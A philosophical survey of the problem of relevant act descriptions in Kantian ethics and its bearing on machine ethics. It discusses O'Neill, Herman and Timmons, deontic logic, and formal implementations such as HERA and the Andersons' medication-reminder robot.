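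Adding an obligation operator brings back a problem with general descriptions. John Horty imagines someone with $5 who can keep the money or gamble it. If he gambles, he will either win another $5 or lose everything. The best possible worlds are those in which he gambles and wins. He gambles in all of them, so by the standard definition it ought to be that he gambles. Yet the case gives him no reason to gamble rather than keep the money. The best outcome is described by "gambling and winning", but he can choose only whether to gamble, not whether he wins.

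Horty and Pacuit add action types, which are general kinds of action such as "turn over the card on the left". A player who turns over that card and finds the queen of diamonds has seen to it that the queen is showing, but not knowingly. She knew which type of action she was performing, but for all she knew, it would turn up another card. Oedipus knew that he was striking a man, but for all he knew, the man was not his father. On this account, he knowingly killed a man but did not knowingly kill his father.

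This is the clearest case here of a logic that separates two true descriptions of an act without evaluating either. It separates them by what the agent knows, so it helps less with a murderer who knows that he is both killing a rival and destroying a collection of cells. Whether the logic needs action types is also disputed. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) offers an alternative without them.

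### Counts-as rules

A user can enter fewer descriptions by writing rules that derive some from others. These rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C", which the philosopher John Searle made famous. For example, saying "I will repay you" while knowing that you cannot might count as making a lying promise.

*On Brute Facts* (Anscombe 1958) is an important philosophical source for such rules. In its main example, a grocer carts potatoes to a customer's house and leaves them there. In normal circumstances, he has thereby supplied the customer with potatoes. Anscombe calls the carting "brute" relative to the supplying, and the supplying "brute" relative to the customer's debt. The debt consists in nothing beyond such facts, but they amount to a debt only in a society with the institution of buying and selling.

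As rules for a machine, the chain might read:

- carts(potatoes) ∧ leaves(potatoes) ∧ normal₁ → supplies(potatoes)
- orders(potatoes) ∧ supplies(potatoes) ∧ normal₂ → owes(money)

The normality conditions are hard to specify. If the grocer had arranged for someone to take the potatoes away again soon afterward, he would not have supplied them. Neither these exceptions nor the exceptions to the debt can be listed in full, so Anscombe thinks we can explain "normal" only by giving examples of exceptions. Some misfortunes are not exceptions, since a customer who suddenly loses everything and goes to prison still owes the grocer.

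Counts-as rules therefore differ from the entailments that the closure rule needs. "He supplied me with potatoes" entails that the potatoes came into my possession, so under the closure rule a duty to supply them implies a duty to bring them into my possession. "He carted potatoes to my house and left them there" has that entailment only if we add that the circumstances were normal. Likewise, a duty to cart the potatoes and leave them there implies a duty to supply them only if we add that condition.

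Someone who knows how shops work can tell whether a delivery is part of a real sale or a film scene without making a moral judgment. It is less clear whether a rule whose conclusion uses a word like "murder" can also avoid moral judgment. If "murder" means wrongful killing, anyone who writes "this kind of killing counts as murder" makes a moral judgment. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, reports that Anscombe rejected that definition. On a view like hers, one rule could classify a killing as murder based on facts about it, and a separate rule could forbid murder, but someone would still have to decide which facts belong in the first rule.

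With enough counts-as rules, a program could derive every description of an act that follows from plain facts, so the user might not have to choose one. If the program forbade an act whenever any of its descriptions was forbidden, John Doe could not escape the prohibition by mentioning his sister's operation, because prohibitions extend to more specific descriptions. For the same reason, the program would also forbid a lie that protects someone from a would-be murderer. To permit that lie, an author has to write an exception into the rule about lying or rank saving a life above telling the truth. Logicians have built systems in which one obligation overrides another, as when a parent misses a lunch appointment to take a choking child to the hospital. These systems derive what follows from a ranking that an author has to provide.

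## O'Neill's solution: the description the agent acts on

Deontic logics rely on an author to enter an act's descriptions and rank the rules that apply to them. O'Neill, in *Acting on Principle* (1975, second edition 2013), takes the description from the agent instead. Kant's test applies to the agent's own maxim, so the relevant description is the one under which the agent intends the act. Anscombe had been O'Neill's tutor at Oxford, and O'Neill knew her objection to Kant's rule. O'Neill used the universal law formula because it is the most formal version of Kant's principle, and therefore the best test of the claim that a formal criterion can guide action.

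### From many principles to one maxim

Indefinitely many principles cover any act, but most of them have nothing to do with why the agent performed it. John Doe's lie to the lender is an instance of a principle about people named John Doe, but he did not act on that principle if he would have told the same lie under another name. O'Neill asks only which of these principles the agent acted on. That question has far fewer answers, and they depend on facts about the agent.

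Milkman reports that O'Neill accepts that her solution works only if each act has one maxim and that maxim is the right principle to assess. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Someone who raises a gun, fires it and kills an enemy seems to act on three maxims at once. O'Neill answers that we can divide the act into phases and test the maxim of each, since every maxim an agent acts on is relevant.

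Milkman objects that nothing determines how to divide the act, and that the whole might be obligatory while one of its phases is forbidden. The agent's plan partly settles the division. The conflict between whole and phase is harder to remove, but O'Neill could adopt the strict rule that an act is wrong if any maxim the agent acts on fails. This rule is much less severe than requiring every maxim that covers the act to pass.

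O'Neill also has an answer to tailored maxims, which she develops through the maxim "I will rob a bank whenever I want money". She holds that anyone who intends an end also intends conditions sufficient to achieve it, along with its normal and predictable results. The contradiction then arises as follows:

1. The robber intends to take the money without interruption.
2. If he wills his maxim as a law, he intends everyone who wants money to rob banks with the same success.
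3. The predictable result is that banks take precautions, and robbery becomes difficult and dangerous.
4. He therefore intends robbery to be difficult while intending his own to go smoothly.

He cannot escape by assuming that the police will never catch him, unless he assumes that they will never catch anyone else either.

Suppose a red-haired man named Ignatz MacGillycuddy plans to rob a bank exactly northeast of his house at 5 p.m. on Thursday. If every man fitting this description robbed such a bank at that hour, the effect on banks would be negligible. O'Neill replies that MacGillycuddy cannot simply claim this maxim, because his intention must really depend on those details.

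This reply suggests that we can test whether a detail belongs to the agent's maxim, without making a moral judgment, by asking whether he would still have acted if that detail were different. If MacGillycuddy would have robbed a bank to the south just as readily, the direction is not part of his maxim. John Doe's name is not part of his maxim for the same reason. His lie is part of it because he relies on the lie to get the money. His sister's operation is part of it only if he would not have lied to pay for something else.

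### Specific intentions and underlying principles

The tennis player who goes to the courts at their emptiest hour is a problem for this solution, because he does act on the maxim that fails. O'Neill's later account of maxims handles him better. She presents it in an essay first published in 1985, which Banham (2012) summarizes in *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing*. In this account, maxims are underlying principles that guide an agent's specific intentions, and the same maxim can lie behind very different acts at different times. Choosing the emptiest hour is then only a specific intention. The player's underlying principle might be to arrange his games so that he doesn't have to wait. If everyone adopted that principle, players would spread themselves over the day, so the principle would pass.

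The later account also requires an agent's specific intentions to provide sufficient means to the underlying aim, to be consistent with one another, and to have no foreseeable results that would defeat the aim.

Timmons objects that underlying principles can be more or less general and nothing determines which level is right. John Doe might say that his principle is to look after his family, and that the lie was merely how he did so on one occasion. Banham offers a way to block this reply. A maxim connects an end with a kind of means that the agent takes to be permissible, so John Doe's maxim is about getting what he wants by deception.

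But the same lie is also a conversation, and "getting what I want by conversation" passes. The check on details helps to choose between the two descriptions, since an honest conversation would not have got him the loan. It helps less in choosing between "deceiving lenders" and "deceiving anyone". Whether John Doe would also deceive a friend is a fact about him, but he may never have faced that choice, and perhaps there is no definite answer.

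### Ignorance, self-deception and sincere bad maxims

A nurse injects a patient from a vial that the manufacturer has mislabeled, and the patient dies. Her maxim was to give the prescribed drug in order to treat him, and it passes. *Killing the patient* is a true description of what she did, but she did not act on that description. *Kantian Reasons for Reasons* (2007) describes an agent's reason for acting as what she believes about the situation, and the nurse did not believe she was giving a lethal drug.

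O'Neill replies that agents should review what they know, consider how reliable their informants are, and act attentively. An agent who has done this can do nothing more to make sure the maxim fits the situation. Timmons points out that this advice seems to need an account of relevance, which O'Neill does without. The nurse knows nothing about the processes in her own neurons either, and nobody thinks she should look into them before giving an injection.

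A defender of O'Neill could say that the nurse's own goal determines what she should check, because the wrong drug would defeat her attempt to treat the patient. This explains why she should check the label, but not why an agent should check for harm that wouldn't affect their goal. A pilot who wants to destroy a weapons factory can succeed without finding out whether there is a hospital next door. We need some reason beyond his goal to hold that he should have found out.

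Self-deception raises a different problem. A manager gives a job to a friend and tells himself that he chose the best candidate. The principle he would sincerely state passes the test, but the one that moved him is about favoring friends and may well fail. O'Neill's solution takes his maxim to be the principle he acted on, so the relevant description stays the same even if he doesn't recognize it.

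The later account makes this easier to accept, because a maxim need not be conscious. Banham explains that we infer maxims by connecting a person's actions with one another. A colleague could look at ten of the manager's appointments, or ask whether he would have hired the same candidate if the two had been strangers. Neither inquiry begins from a moral premise about favoritism. But the manager cannot apply the test correctly until he recognizes that his own explanation for the hire is false.

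The sincere agent is the hardest case, because there is no mistake to correct. Milkman imagines someone whose maxim is to make one false promise in his life. If everyone did the same, promising would survive, and Milkman thinks people would keep their promises more reliably than they do now. O'Neill expects that honest agents will not, on the whole, claim such specific maxims. Most people who tell one convenient lie would indeed tell another. But a man who really would stop at one has stated his maxim honestly, and it passes.

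O'Neill has a better reply to a murderer who says he intended only to destroy a collection of cells. She holds that people intend the predictable results of their actions, and he knows his victim will die, so he intends the death as well. Milkman doubts this view of intention. A bank robber assumes that the bank will still exist when he arrives, but it is strange to say that he intends it to exist. The view also implies that the murderer intends the noise of the shot and the stain on the carpet, so someone again has to choose among the descriptions.

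Callousness can also be sincere. Kant's comfortable man fails the test only because he may someday need help. Milkman repeats a counterexample that the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff heard from a graduate student, in which a man resolves never to pursue an end that requires other people's cooperation, and to give up any end that turns out to require it. This man could will universal selfishness without contradiction, and his policy resembles that of Stoics such as Epictetus. O'Neill might answer that hardly anyone could keep to this policy, since a man with a broken leg would have to give up walking, but the counterexample would still hold for the rare person who could.

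*Maxim Tokens and Maxim Types* accepts that verdicts can vary in this way. It argues that Kant's test applies to a maxim as a particular agent holds it, so what is permissible for one agent may not be for another.

### Deciding rightly and acting rightly

These cases lead to the charge that the test measures only whether agents acted rightly in their own view. In the 1975 book, O'Neill accepts much of this charge. She distinguishes contexts of action, in which someone has to decide what to do, from contexts of assessment, in which someone judges the act from outside, often with better information. Agents cannot take both positions at once when they decide. They can learn from Kant's theory "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right". O'Neill concedes that the theory has no method for finding the relevant description in a context of assessment, but thinks contexts of action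 matter most for the moral life.

Timmons calls the resulting problem "O'Neill's challenge" and states it with three definitions.

- An act is objectively right if it really is right, whatever anyone believes about it.
- It is weakly subjectively right if the agent honestly believes that it is objectively right.
- It is strongly subjectively right if the agent also holds that belief rationally.

On O'Neill's interpretation, the universal law test can establish only that an act is strongly subjectively right. Establishing more would require a theory of objective relevance, which specifies the features of an act and its circumstances that a maxim must mention. Timmons believes Kant's principle of treating humanity as an end can provide one.

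Milkman argues, more harshly, that if the test requires only an honest description, then all honest descriptions are equally good, and the problem of relevant descriptions has disappeared only because nobody is trying to find out which acts are right. He compares the solution to a rule that any description an agent offers is correct, which would let a murderer describe his crime as something "done at 3 p.m." The comparison is unfair to O'Neill, because the murderer did not kill in order to do something at 3 p.m. and cannot choose his intention afterward.

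"By their own lights" also overstates the concession. The test uses the agent's own description of the act, but the verdict does not depend on whether the agent thinks the act is right. A borrower may sincerely and even thoughtfully believe that lying to lenders is right, and the test still rejects his maxim. The concession is still large, because two people who do the same thing with the same results can receive different verdicts.

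In the later essay, as Banham presents it, O'Neill makes this less of a problem by using the test mainly to assess the moral worth of acting on a maxim, and only secondarily the rightness of outward acts. *Maxims, Responsibility and Causal Laws* illustrates the distinction with a merchant who charges a fair price because justice requires it. A second merchant might charge the same price only to attract customers. We can tell the two apart if their maxims include their ends.

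Milkman had already replied to a similar move in the 1975 book. A theory that judges people by their motives never had to solve the problem of relevant descriptions, because someone who honestly misdescribes a situation can still mean well. The move also creates a problem for anyone who wants a program to permit or forbid acts. A swindler might repay a small debt to win a lender's trust and then steal a larger sum. His maxim fails, but the program should not forbid him to repay the debt.

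### Intentions as input to a formal system

A formal system built on O'Neill's solution needs a premise about someone's intention. For John Doe it might be

Intends(Doe, promises falsely, gets the money).

A claim about which description an agent acts on is psychological. It may be difficult to establish, but we can make it without deciding whether lying is wrong or important. This holds even when the agent thinks in moral terms. Someone who says "Smith intends to punish a traitor" describes how Smith sees his act without endorsing it, although the system could not universalize the maxim without a definition of "traitor".

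The logic has to limit what can be inferred from premises about an agent's intentions. If the old man on the road is Oedipus's father, ordinary predicate logic lets us replace "the old man" with "Oedipus's father" anywhere. O'Neill's solution requires blocking that replacement inside an intention, because it would imply that Oedipus intends to kill his father. The logic also cannot extend an intention to everything the intended act entails, as the closure rule does for obligations, because people do not intend all the logical consequences of their plans.

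O'Neill (2018) holds in *From Principles to Practice* that we will never find ethical algorithms that resolve moral issues, and that we must use practical judgment to apply principles to situations.

When a machine acts, it is unclear whose intention belongs in the premise. The question doesn't arise for Singh's program because it only tests maxims that a person has entered. It would arise if the military drone in Singh's example chose its own targets and, for instance, bombed the weapons factory beside the hospital.

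Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent. Programmers have intentions, but this one may have written the code years before the factory existed, so the intention can only have been general, such as destroying weapons factories to shorten a war. Such an intention fits O'Neill's later view of maxims as underlying principles. It also leaves the programmer, like the nurse, ignorant of the particular facts, unless the code contains a rule about hospitals. The officer who launches the drone may know about the hospital and intend the strike anyway. The same explosion would then fall under two people's maxims, and the verdicts could differ.

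The alternative is to look for the intention in the drone. If a maxim is a principle that somebody wills, and the drone has no will, then it has no maxim and O'Neill's solution doesn't select a description. We could define the drone's maxim more loosely, as the goal it pursues and the conditions its choice depends on. Engineers could then apply the check on details more easily to the drone than to a person, because they could delete the hospital from the drone's input and run the program again.

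If the drone bombs the factory both times, the hospital is not one of the conditions in its maxim. On O'Neill's view of predictable results, the patients' deaths would be part of the maxim only if the drone had predicted them. An engineer who thinks the hospital should have made a difference is relying on a moral judgment that is not in any record of the drone's goals.

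## Herman's and Timmons's solutions: moral knowledge selects the description

O'Neill takes the relevant description from the agent, which requires no moral knowledge. Timmons and Barbara Herman, another Kant scholar, think that people need moral knowledge to word a maxim properly, and that this is not a defect in the universal law test.

### Rules of moral salience

Herman set out this view in "The Practice of Moral Judgment", a 1985 essay later included in a 1993 book of the same name. According to Tucker (2025), in *Freedom and the Formalization of Experience*, the essay starts with why the people in Kant's examples examine their maxims: they already suspect something is wrong with them. The man who needs a loan has doubts about making a lying promise, whereas nobody has doubts about patting a dog. He has these doubts before he tests his maxim, so they must come from something other than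 the test.

Herman thinks the descriptions come from rules of moral salience, which are learned rules for recognizing the features of a situation that need moral attention, such as injury, deception and distress. Children learn that injuring people matters partly because adults say so and partly because they know what it is like to be hurt. In Herman's words, the rules "constitute the structure of moral sensitivity"; they are not facts or instructions that people consult on moral occasions. Some people are more sensitive than others and notice subtler signs of distress. Tucker adds that a Kantian has a duty to become more sensitive.

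In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) later compared this ability to reading. Unlike speech, literacy does not develop naturally from social life, so somebody has to teach it. Literacy also takes more than information. A person who can name and date the great operas of the nineteenth century but cannot hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate.

Vaccarino Bremner quotes Herman as saying that the rules of salience are "not themselves moral rules". A duty requires or forbids an act, while a rule of salience only identifies a feature that the agent has to consider. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives each rule the form "x is morally salient", where x is a natural feature such as lying or helping. "Lying is morally salient" can be true even if some lies are permissible, so the rules can be simple. Herman leaves out their exceptions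 because, she says, rules meant to guide an ordinary person's perception cannot be very complex.

It can be hard to separate noticing a feature from judging the act. O'Neill holds that someone who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner replies that anyone who sees the scene as "bullying" rather than "teasing" already has a reason to intervene instead of laughing it off. This is a good reply when the rule contains a morally loaded term, but a rule that drew attention to a crying child, without the word "bullying", would leave more to decide.

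### A stolen loaf

Tucker illustrates the rules with someone who thinks of stealing bread for a starving child. Suppose a father with no money takes a loaf from a shop. "Moving a loaf from a shelf to a bag", "getting food for my child" and "taking a loaf on a Tuesday" are all true descriptions of what he does. The rules would shape his maxim roughly as follows:

1. He has learned that taking other people's property needs attention, so the maxim has to mention that the bread belongs to the shopkeeper and that he will not pay.
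2. He has learned that danger to life needs attention, so the maxim has to mention that the child is starving.
3. Whether he could feed the child without stealing matters for the same reasons, so the maxim has to mention that he has no other means.
4. He has learned no rule about days of the week or the color of bags, so he leaves these out.

The result is "When my child is starving and I have no other way to get food, I will take bread from a shop without paying, in order to feed the child". He then applies the universal law test to this maxim. On the practical reading, the maxim fails if parents like him could not get bread once everyone adopted it. If few families are starving, shops can bear the losses and the maxim passes. In a famine, shopkeepers might lock their doors, and it might fail. The rules of salience determine how the maxim is worded, but not whether it passes.

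They would also settle which of John Doe's five maxims to test. His maxim has to mention the lie and his sister's operation, but not his name or the mole on his shoulder. O'Neill's check on details excludes the mole only if he would have lied even without it. Herman's rules exclude it even if he sincerely treats it as a reason, because nobody who has learned to recognize what matters morally would think a mole does.

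### Do the rules assume what the test should prove?

Herman's rules seem to bring in the moral content that the test was supposed to supply. If people learn to notice deception because deception is usually wrong, they have made part of the moral evaluation before they apply the test. Timmons cites a similar remark by R. M. Hare, who grants that we can describe a situation without making a moral judgment, but says that when we decide which features of the description are morally relevant, "we are already in the moral business".

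Herman replies that the rules come before the test but not before the moral law. According to Tucker, the argument relies on what Kant called the fact of reason, which is our awareness that the moral law binds us. This awareness includes a conception of ourselves as persons among other persons, each of whom is an end in itself and can make claims on the rest. The features that the rules pick out matter because of what persons are. Herman therefore requires a set of rules to answer three questions before anyone applies the test:

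- Who is a moral agent, or an end in itself?
- What conditions do such beings need in order to act as agents?
- What distinguishes a reasonable claim on other people from an unreasonable one?

Deception, for example, is salient under the second question, because someone who decides based on a lie is not in control of the decision.

This reply gives the rules a source within Kant's theory, so they are not just common opinions added to it. It does not make them morally neutral, since "Who is an end in itself?" is a moral question. Herman does not claim that they are neutral, and says they supply "descriptive moral categories" for maxims. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, quotes this phrase with a "sic", perhaps because it is odd to call a category both descriptive and moral.

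O'Neill also doubts that Kant's passages on the fact of reason support Herman, because she takes them to concern the status of practical reason and not how people judge cases. Vaccarino Bremner doubts it because Kant, in those passages, moves directly from the moral law to the universal law formula and calls that formula the fundamental law. If the two are the same, the moral law cannot guide the wording of maxims, because the formula applies only to maxims already worded. These objections concern Herman's reading of Kant, so a defender could still take the conception of persons from another part of Kant's theory. Tsu reads Herman as taking the content of the rules from Kant's principle that we should treat humanity as an end.

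### What if a community teaches bad rules?

In the 1997 lectures, Herman says that the moral values people grow up with are social values, and that some of them come from unjust institutions. Suppose children in a slaveholding town learn that taking another man's slave is theft, but learn nothing about what the slave wants for himself. One of them grows up to act on the maxim "When I find runaway property, I will return it to its owner". The maxim passes the universal law test, but it doesn't mention that the property is a man.

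Herman again answers by appealing to the conception of persons. The runaway makes plans and pursues them, as the townspeople do. They think it matters when someone robs or deceives them because they are persons, and this reason applies to him as well. As Tucker explains, if a community's rules treat only some people's suffering as significant, the moral law gives its members grounds to revise those rules. In the later book *Moral Literacy*, Herman says that moral literacy begins with acknowledging "the difference between persons and things", which the town has failed to do.

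But the rules also affect what people notice, so those with the worst rules are badly placed to correct them. Tucker expects that people will eventually feel and express what is wrong with the rules. Herman calls improving them a practical task for a community and thinks it highly unlikely that there is one final set.

In the meantime, some maxims built on defective rules will pass the test. Herman accepts this, but denies that every failure to do what morality requires is equally bad. Someone who says something false while believing it is not a liar, and "omniscience is not a condition of agency". This may excuse a person who could not have known better. The slaveholding town is harder to excuse, because anyone there could have asked the runaway why he ran. Excusing people also doesn't correct the test's verdict. If a programmer from that town gave a machine the town's rules, it would classify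 returning the runaway as permissible even if it made no logical errors.

### Timmons's division of roles

Timmons looks for the relevant descriptions in Kant's humanity formula, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant said that this formula and the universal law formula were fundamentally the same, but Timmons thinks they have different roles. He takes the humanity formula to be Kant's criterion of right and wrong, and the universal law test to be only a decision procedure.

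A theory's criterion and its decision procedure can differ a great deal. For example, the criterion might be that the right act produces the most happiness overall, while the procedure is for people to look after their own happiness, because they are bad at calculating the total and do better this way. In Kant's case, Timmons thinks that a lie is wrong because of what it does to the person deceived, and that the failure of the liar's maxim is only a reliable sign that the lie is wrong.

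The proposal selects a description in four steps:

1. The humanity formula makes an act's effects on humanity the basis of its rightness or wrongness. "Humanity" here means people's capacity to choose ends and act for reasons, along with the natural and social tendencies that support this capacity, such as self-preservation.
2. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant works this out as a system of duties. Some forbid suicide, gluttony, lying, avarice, servility, ingratitude, malice and envy, while others require us to develop our talents and help people in need.
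3. Each item on the list is also an action description. If it is true of an act, it is morally relevant and belongs in the maxim.
4. The agent applies the universal law test to that maxim.

When someone lies to a would-be murderer about where the victim is, both "lying" and "saving a life" are relevant descriptions. The maxim must therefore mention the lie, the murderer's question and the purpose of saving an innocent person. Timmons thinks this maxim can presumably be a universal law. The proposal also excludes tailored maxims, since only morally relevant details may qualify a maxim. Some details are relevant only in certain cases, as when a person's age bears on whether saving money on food is avarice but may not matter in other cases.

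We can exclude some features without relying on a particular moral theory. For example, the fact that an able person could have saved a drowning child does not count against a bystander in a wheelchair, who could not. Proper names may also be irrelevant on formal grounds. But these restrictions leave most descriptions in place, and Timmons thinks we can choose among them only by using a moral theory.

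### Is the proposal circular?

Timmons accepts that these maxims are morally loaded and says the maxims in Kant's own examples are too. He denies that this makes the test objectionably circular, because he thinks it was never meant to derive moral conclusions from neutral descriptions. People begin with a presumption that lying is wrong and use the test to find out whether anything in the case overcomes it.

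We can describe an act as a lie without first knowing that this particular lie is wrong, so the proposal is not plainly circular. In the case of the would-be murderer, one relevant description counts against the act and another counts in favor of it, so we still need the test to reach a verdict. We need it much less for an ordinary lying promise, because the presumption already gives the answer. Timmons concedes that we could reach this answer from the humanity formula alone. He still recommends the universal law test because people like to make exceptions for themselves, and the test makes them look at their own case impartially.

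There may also be a less direct circle. Marcus George Singer argued that we cannot tell whether an act treats someone merely as a means until we have decided, by some other standard, whether it is wrong. If that standard is the universal law test, then the test needs a description of the act, the description depends on the humanity formula, and the humanity formula depends on the result of the test.

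Timmons avoids this circle if the humanity formula has content of its own. He says that a lying promise is manipulative and interferes with the other person's autonomy, and we can establish that someone has been manipulated without applying the universal law test. This approach works best for lying, which we can define without saying that it is wrong. It works less well for gluttony, avarice and servility, which mean eating, saving or deferring too much, because applying these terms requires someone to judge how much is too much.

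Kant's list of duties could introduce circularity if the duties were chosen to fit verdicts already accepted. Vaccarino Bremner (2023), in *Critical discussion of recent work in Kantian ethics*, compares later books by Timmons and Herman on this point. Timmons argues that Kant derived the duties from his supreme principle. Herman finds the attempts to reconstruct such a derivation ad hoc and thinks they ultimately rely on the results people want. If Herman is right, the list gives Timmons less independent support than he needs.

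Herman now thinks of duties as parts of a connected system, which makes any list of separate descriptions look too simple. In one of her examples, a borrower repays a loan by check on the day the lender needs the money, but after the banks have closed. The description "repaid the loan that day" is true, but the borrower has not done what the duty requires. We can see why only if we know what the repayment was for.

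### A program for the humanity formula

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Bentzen and Lindner (2017) turned the humanity formula into a program. It applies the formula directly, without using the universal law test. The program is part of HERA, a software library meant for robots and other artificial agents.

A user describes a situation to the program in a "Kantian causal agency model". Its main parts are:

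- A, B and C: the available actions, the background conditions and the possible consequences;
- F: equations that state what causes what;
- G: the goals of each action;
- P: the "moral patients", meaning the persons who count, including the agent;
- K: a record of which actions and consequences affect which persons, with a plus sign for a good effect and a minus sign for a bad one.

For someone who presses a switch in order to read, F might contain

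lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken.

The program treats one thing as a cause of another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. It checks this by making the first false and recalculating.

The formula then needs only a few definitions. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. Bentzen and Lindner offer two definitions of treating someone as a means:

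- Reading 1: the action, or something it causes, affects the person and is a cause of one of the goals.
- Reading 2: the action, or any direct consequence of it, affects the person, whether or not this contributes to a goal.

An action is permitted when everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. Writing p for a person, the condition is

for every p in P, Means(p) → End(p).

The two readings can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The one person's death does not help save the five, so Reading 1 permits the diversion. Reading 2 forbids it, because the diversion affects that person and none of its goals benefits them. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model.

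One of their worked examples is the lying promise. Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends to keep it forever. The model contains:

- one action, *borrow*, and one consequence, *keep*;
- the equation keep := borrow;
- two persons, Alice and Bob;
- one goal, *keep*;
- a plus sign for Bob and a minus sign for Alice, both for *borrow* and for *keep*.

Borrowing affects Alice and causes Bob's goal, so he treats her as a means on both readings. His only goal affects her negatively, so he does not treat her as an end, and the program therefore forbids the loan.

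This model does not represent the lie. A user could rename *borrow* as "ask a lender for money" and get the same verdict, because the program does not use the names' meanings. This removes one form of the problem of relevant descriptions, since a user cannot make a murder permissible just by renaming it "destroys a collection of cells".

The verdict depends instead on whom the action affects and whether it helps or harms them, and the user has to enter both. If we change Alice's sign for *keep* from minus to plus, the definitions permit Bob to cheat her. They also permit it if we leave her out, because the condition applies only to people in the model.

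The user also has to enter the goals, as O'Neill's solution would require. In another example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see how much Alice likes them. The program forbids this, but permits it if the user adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals.

The choice of goal has a larger effect in the model of suicide. Bob wants relief from severe pain, but Bentzen and Lindner enter his death as the goal and record that being dead affects nobody, because Bob no longer exists to benefit from it. The program forbids the act because no goal affects Bob positively. If they had entered "the pain ends" as the only goal and marked it as positive for Bob, their definitions would have permitted the suicide, just as they permit him to have a leg amputated to survive. The verdict therefore depends on a disputed view about whether death can benefit the person who dies, which the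 program cannot check.

Some of these entries require more moral judgment than others. Saying that Alice is worse off without her $100 evaluates her interests without claiming that anyone has wronged her. But K records only plus and minus signs, not amounts. On Reading 2, if slamming a door affects Bob's neighbor at all, Bob may slam it only if one of his goals benefits the neighbor. Someone therefore has to decide which effects are too slight to enter, and this is a judgment of moral importance. Deciding who belongs in P is even more clearly a moral judgment.

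The formula also needs a supplement to cover duties to help. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks on, he is not using her, so the program permits him to walk on under both readings. Bentzen and Lindner add a principle requiring the agent to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

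### What a programmer would have to write down

To implement Herman's solution, a programmer would need rules that say when a maxim has to mention a feature. Two of them might be:

- deceives(x, y) ∧ person(y) → mention(deceives(x, y))
- endangers(x, y) ∧ person(y) → mention(endangers(x, y))

The programmer would also have to define "person", write a test for each feature, and instruct the program to leave every other feature out of the maxim.

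It is hard to say when such a list would be complete. Tsu argues that almost any natural feature can be salient in the right context. Wearing yellow shoelaces matters if you have promised your girlfriend you would, and acting on a Tuesday matters if a close friend's funeral is that day. One could reply that a rule about promises already covers the shoelaces. Tsu answers that someone who takes promises seriously may still fail to notice his shoelaces after a long day's work. This is a reasonable point about human perception, but fatigue would not stop a program with a record of the promise from working out that black shoelaces would break it.

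Tsu's other examples are features that the rules would pick out even when those features do not matter, such as the pain a nurse causes by drawing blood, or a lie told in a game of bluffing. A maxim that mentions the lie does no harm if it also mentions that the players have agreed to bluff. But the program will include their agreement only if another rule makes consent salient. A program can store many more rules than a child can learn, but people still have to think of them.

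To implement Timmons's solution, the programmer would start from Kant's list of duties and define each term on it. "Lying" might need only facts about what the speaker believes and intends. "Gluttony" would need a limit on eating, and "avarice" a limit on saving that varies with age. The programmer would also need to add the features that become relevant only in particular cases.

With either solution, programmers could make most of these moral judgments before the machine is given its first case. They could not then leave out a fact because they disliked the verdict. For example, if the drone's data showed patients in the hospital next to the factory it bombs, the rule about endangering persons would include the hospital in the drone's maxim.

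## Hooker and Kim's solution: the most general reasons the agent accepts

Herman and Timmons use moral knowledge to word a maxim, but Hooker and Kim want machine ethics to rely on moral intuition as little as possible. They propose that a programmer write down the agent's reasons for an act, in the most general form the agent accepts, and then apply a version of the universal law test to them. They developed the proposal in opposition to a system that learns from ethicists' moral verdicts.

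### A system that learns from ethicists

*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes how Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a small humanoid robot to remind patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer, who would usually be a doctor. They based their system on a theory of W. D. Ross, who also criticized Kant's treatment of lying. Ross held that people have several basic duties, each of which can give way to another in a particular case.

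In 2018, Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, discussed a case in which the medicine would only make the patient more comfortable. On their account, the system scores the two options on three duties:

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Do not notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The scores alone do not decide the case. Anderson and Anderson rely on the medical ethics literature for the verdict that the robot should not notify anyone. They give a learning program several such verdicts, and it searches for a rule that fits them all. The resulting rule is that a robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

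In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) use a later program, GenEth, which starts with no list of morally relevant features. An ethicist enters the features of each case, how strongly each is present, and which act is better. If two cases have the same features but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. An ethicist who stands by both verdicts must then add a feature or use a finer scale. The ethicist therefore chooses the description of a case partly to fit a moral verdict already given.

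Five ethicists later answered 28 questions each and agreed with the system on 123 of their 140 answers. This result is slightly inflated because one of the five worked on the project and agreed with the system every time, and 60% of the questions came from cases used in training. The other four agreed with the system on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

Hooker and Kim object that moral intuitions are unreliable because irrelevant details influence them, and that professional ethicists do no better than other people. They also think the system is useless where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson accept that machines should not make decisions in such cases, but Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that if intuitions are only evidence of what is right, we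 need an independent way to check them, and could then use that method without asking ethicists. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Ross compared the convictions of thoughtful people to the observations of a science, and scientists check observations largely against other observations.

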